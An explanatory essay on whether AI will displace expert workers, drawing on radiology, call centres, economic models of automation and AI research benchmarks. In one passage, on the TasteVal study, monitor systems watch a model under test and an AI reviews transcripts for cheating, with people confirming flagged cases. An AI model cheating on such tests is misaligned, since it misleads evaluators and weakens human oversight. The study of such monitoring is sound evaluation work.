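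A legislature could reduce these drawbacks by writing its reasons into the law. If it requires sign-off because software makes too many mistakes, it can set the error rate below which the requirement ends and pay independent experts to measure it. It can also require companies to report how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overturn the software's decision. A right to contest a decision could be permanent, since even a very accurate system would decide a few people's cases wrongly.

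## Which expert roles remain

A service can hand a smaller share of its cases to people and still employ as many of them if the number of cases grows. Suppose doctors decide all 10,000 of a service's prescription renewals each year, and software then takes over 90% of the requests. If volume grows fivefold, the doctors handle 5,000 requests a year, half as many as before. If it grows tenfold, they handle 10,000, as many as before.

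The requests that still reach a doctor are probably harder than average, so each may take longer.

| Requests a year | Human share | Requests that doctors handle | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 15 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 | 420 | 1,250 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 830 | 2,500 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 83 | 250 |

If each case takes a doctor 15 minutes, even fivefold growth in cases leaves the doctors with more work than they started with. But to keep the number of human cases constant, the total must grow by a factor of one divided by the share that humans handle. That means tenfold growth if humans handle 10% of cases and a hundredfold if they handle 1%. If they handle none, no amount of growth is enough.

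How far volume can grow depends on the service. Cheaper prescription renewals would reach some patients who now go without their blood-pressure tablets, but few patients would want much more medicine than they take now. Use of medical scans and legal advice could grow more, because cost or waiting times probably keep many people from getting them.

### Radiologists since 2016

Radiology grew despite a famous forecast that it would shrink. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

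American hospitals kept hiring radiologists after Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was a little under 10%. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his remark was too broad, that he was speaking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

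One reason is that radiologists do much more than read images. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all the interpretation and the rest of the job took as long as before, the same radiologists could handle about 56% more patients, so hospitals would need fewer of them only if imaging grew by less than that. Hospitals also tend to order more scans when reading them becomes faster and cheaper.

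Many radiology AI products were designed to detect only a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything unusual. Accuracy often dropped when a hospital used a product on images unlike those its makers had tested it on. Regulators and insurers mostly expected a doctor to sign the report.

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, writes in slides for a World Bank conference that the survival of radiologists' jobs doesn't seem to be due to "any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI". He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. His claim about capability probably goes too far, since radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues made good use of patient information that the AI didn't have. But they would lose that advantage if the AI were given the same information.

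If growth in scanning has protected radiologists, their numbers could fall once that growth slows. If the law has protected them, a change in the law could remove many jobs within a few years. If their work beyond reading images has protected them, better image software alone won't reduce their numbers much.

By 2026, there was much stronger evidence than in 2016 that software could take over some of radiologists' reading. In the MASAI trial, software cut mammogram readings by 44%, though a radiologist still read every examination, and one product has had European approval since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Even Hinton's longer limit of ten years has passed without the profession disappearing. Following the advice to stop training radiologists would have left hospitals short of them even if the technical forecast had been right, because hospitals would still have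 had to wait for software that they could legally and safely use alone.

### Call centres

Customer service should be easier to automate than radiology. Human agents work entirely by text or speech, most mistakes do little harm, and few laws reserve the work for a licensed person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) compares that forecast with the industry's continued growth in the Philippines.

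The number of call centre jobs worldwide has started to fall. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, which had not happened in any previous quarter since the data began in 2009. The most recent drop was the steepest.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment rose in step with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. AI is a plausible cause, since a general slump would have hit other office jobs too, but something else may have reduced demand for call centres in particular.

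In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of about 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The global and Philippine figures are compatible if work is moving to cheaper countries while the worldwide total shrinks. AI may be helping it move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software removes language barriers. An early AI tool that translated eBay listings had a similar effect on goods, raising international exports by 17.5%.

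The industry has grown in the Philippines, but it might have grown faster without AI. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped agents resolve 15% more customer issues per hour. At that rate, the same workload needs 13% fewer agents, so demand has to grow by 15% to keep everyone employed.

A fall in employment can also mislead, because AI may not have caused it. Outsourcing jobs in Jamaica fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000, but industry leaders quoted in Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) attribute the losses to low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers. They have an interest in reassuring clients and staff, but a hurricane is a plausible reason for call centres to close.

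Some companies have cut support staff and then changed their minds. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. The bank had said the bot reduced calls, while the staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones.

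These reversals show that managers can overestimate their software, but they're weak evidence that the jobs will last. Klarna kept its chatbot while it recruited, and by late 2025 it said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents. A company that removes people too early may be able to remove them safely two years later.

Even if many expert roles remain, they often go to people other than those whose work was automated. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

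### Why machines might leave some work to people

Employment figures cover only jobs under the AI of the past few years, so economists have to rely on models to predict what happens when AI can do nearly everything. The case for lasting human work depends on a few arguments about prices.

Automating part of an expert's job can make the rest more valuable when the tasks depend on each other. Suppose a doctor spends ten minutes of each appointment on records and ten minutes talking with the patient. If software takes over the records, the doctor can see twice as many patients in an hour. Conversation is then the *bottleneck*, the step that limits how many patients the clinic can treat, and each hour of the doctor's time can bring in twice as much money. The doctor benefits only if software can't also take over the conversation and enough new patients come at the old price. If the clinic has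 to halve its price to fill the extra appointments, the doctor's hour brings in no more than before.

Human experts might also keep some roles even if machines were better at everything. Suppose a set of chips could earn $500 an hour in drug research or replace a doctor whose appointments bring in $200 an hour. The owner will use the chips for research and leave the appointments to the doctor, even if the chips would do those better too. This is *comparative advantage*, where each side does the work for which it gives up the least value elsewhere.

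Comparative advantage guarantees the doctor some work, but not a good income. If engineers make the software a hundred times more efficient, using it to replace the doctor for an hour means giving up only $5 of research. A clinic would then pay the doctor no more than about $5 for that hour, unless the doctor offers something the software can't.

Customers may also simply prefer a person. People go to concerts although recordings are cheaper and have fewer wrong notes. But customers must be willing to pay enough to cover the cost of the person. If patients would pay $5 extra for a doctor to review their prescription and the review costs $20, most will end up with the software. The preference may also weaken as the software improves, if people wanted a human agent only because the chatbot kept misunderstanding them. Tuncdogan and Acar, two business academics, write in Scientific American's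 *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity* that friends and relatives could provide the human touch for free, with AI supplying the expertise.

### Restrepo's model and its rivals

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if AI can eventually do all work. Restrepo is an economist at Yale University who also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic. In the model, people or computers can do any task:

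> work done = human labour + Q/α

Q is the computing power used on the task, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. If no machine can do the task, α is infinite. The model assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that total computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without ever more *bottleneck work*, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Energy production, science and logistics are likely examples. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of *supplementary work*, which might include hospitality, design, customer support, the work of courts and academic economics.

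In the model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. Suppose diagnosis and treatment are both bottlenecks, and computers do all the diagnosis while people do all the treatment. As computing power grows, the economy can produce more diagnoses, but the amount of treatment stays the same. Extra computing power is then worth more in treatment, so computers start doing treatment too, though people may still work alongside them.

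Nobody will pay a person more for a unit of labour than it would cost to have a computer do it. That cost is A·α, where A is the value of what one more unit of computing power produces and α is the amount of computing power needed to do the work. People therefore earn the most at whatever is most expensive to automate. Wages stay positive, but their share of the economy's total income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows.

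Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. An individual radiologist could still lose most of their income while total wages rose. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if things like land and energy were also scarce, a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

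How soon this would matter depends on how scarce computing power is. Restrepo estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second, and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, the computers equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so comparative advantage would protect human work for a long time. But software doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to renew a prescription, and a chatbot can already answer many customers for a few cents each. Scarcity will therefore protect only work that takes a lot of computing.

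In other models, people still have essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps most of Restrepo's framework but assumes that some essential physical tasks are much harder to automate than mental ones. If even one of these tasks stays impossible for machines, people continue to do essential work however much computing power there is. If machines can do all of them but need a great deal of computing power, people keep the work only if computing power stops growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, in reply to Restrepo, that the real bottleneck is the cost of human verification, and predicts that people will give AI its goals, check its output and take on liability for it.

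| Model | Main assumption | Human work in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrepo | Machines can do every task at some finite cost, and computing power grows without limit | Possibly some supplementary work, with pay capped by the cost of computing |
| *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* | An essential physical task stays impossible for machines, or stays expensive while computing power stops growing | Essential physical work |
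| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Checking AI's work still depends on people | Direction, verification and liability |

The disagreement is about whether machines will eventually be able to do every essential task at an affordable price. If they can, essential work will no longer depend on people. If even one essential task needs a person, people keep that task, and it becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. The same question applies to verification, because in Restrepo's model checking is one more task that computers can learn. Defenders of the verification argument would have to explain why checking is different, perhaps because the law requires a person to do it.

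Models for forecasting automation still treat these matters crudely. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses the same number for every task and every year to represent how well AI can substitute for human labour. It doesn't yet include laws that protect occupations such as judges and lawyers, although it lists such laws as a possible addition.

In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the main limit, automation is gradual and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the main limit is that nobody has worked out how to automate a task, the people who do it can become scarce and very well paid while the work around theirs gets cheaper. Their pay then drops suddenly once software can do the last part of their job. The model would predict high pay like that of radiologists in 2025 shortly before such a drop, but a lasting shortage would also produce it,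 so a medical student choosing a specialty can't tell from salaries alone which is happening.

### Specifying and supervising AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most experts to keep working but at different tasks. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They argue that companies will pay for this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. Narayanan compares the change to the Industrial Revolution, which redefined work almost completely.

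A doctor in this future would decide which drugs the prescription renewal software may handle, set the rules for escalation, and investigate when patients are harmed. Some of this division of work already exists in coding, where users of Anthropic's coding agent made most decisions about what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to the agent.

Critics object to the analogy. When machines took over physical labour, people moved into mental work, which machines couldn't do. If machines take over mental work too, it isn't obvious what work people would move into next. Supervising software is also mental work that AI can learn to do.

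AI systems can already do some of the work of human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments, and used other AI systems for most of the supervision. One system wrote the code and ran the experiments, and two more monitored the messages between it and the model under test. After each run, another AI read the transcripts to check whether the model had cheated, and people confirmed the cases it flagged. A few years ago, researchers would have had to do nearly all of this themselves.

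People still wrote the rules that the monitors enforced, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that specifying tasks will remain human work. But writing rules for thousands of runs takes far fewer people than watching the runs. If supervising a task takes 2% of the human labour that doing it once did, the amount of work must grow fiftyfold to employ as many people. Experts could therefore keep control of AI in every clinic while most of their colleagues lost their jobs.

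*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that they don't apply this argument to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. Anyone who thinks AI will become better than people at supervision as well as at the work rejects their premise and has little reason to accept their conclusion.

Tuncdogan and Acar expect AI to take every job eventually, and think the last to go will be the "human feedback provider", who tells AI what people want. They reason that a computer that understood people completely could do any human job. They may be right, but this is a role for customers more than for experts. Patients, for example, can tell the software what they want without medical training.

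### How fast the boundary is moving

The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

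In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. AI's 97% failure rate on freelance projects in late 2025 would have been a very poor basis for forecasting that freelancers were safe.

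A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that clients can do without 41.3% of freelancers, because someone has to check every project to find out which ones the agent got right. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, the agent costs $20, and a careful check costs $100. Trying the agent first costs $120, and 59% of the time the client also has to pay the professional. The average cost is about $472, which is $128 less than hiring the professional directly. At the 2025 success rate, the average would have been $705, which is more than the professional charges.

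In this example, trying the agent first saves money once it succeeds on a fifth of the projects, so a business that ignored AI at a 2.5% success rate could have good reason to change its whole process at 41.3%. Employment may therefore hardly change while the software improves from very bad to mediocre, then change quickly. The client also pays an expert to check every project, which is new work, though at a sixth of the price of the old work.

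The index leaves out work, such as tutoring, that depends on dealing with the client in person or over a long time. Its results therefore apply less to a doctor who knows a patient than to an architect who receives a complete brief.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Progress has been much less clear in choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and could then revise their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

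The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have agreed with them in 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Newer models haven't improved on that result. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply in the year those models came out, so getting better at projects doesn't seem to have made models much better at this kind of judgment.

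The test doesn't show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before talking to each other, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and agreement reached 77% partly because Baig and colleagues kept the pairs people felt most certain about. On an ordinary pair of proposals, a second expert might be little more help than a model. Baig and colleagues also think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals addressed different questions.

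Models do much better when they can learn from results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Each could propose an experiment, see the result and propose another, with up to 40 hours of computing time. To reach the same score, the best human expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, which most research lacks.

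Two other studies fit this pattern. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The models picked up the same topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals were AI-generated rated the models' proposals furthest behind the real papers on their chances of success. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had models propose and rank 415 small experiments, and a separate system then tried to run them all. The experiment a model ranked first turned out to be the most valued one more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke couldn't show that the models' rankings were better than picking the experiment written down first. AI models also judged the results, so the study is weaker evidence than a comparison with human experts would be.

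Experts seem to keep their advantage longest where they have to commit to a decision before any results come in, and where the results take years or are hard to score. Examples include choosing a research programme and deciding whether to operate on a frail patient. Even there, the advantage might come from experience that future models could learn from, if someone recorded enough of these decisions and their outcomes.

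A laboratory that accepts this evidence would have its researchers choose the problems and AI run most of the experiments. Each researcher could then direct many more experiments. The laboratory might keep all its researchers and study more problems, or keep a few and study as many as it does now, depending on how many problems it thinks are worth paying to solve.
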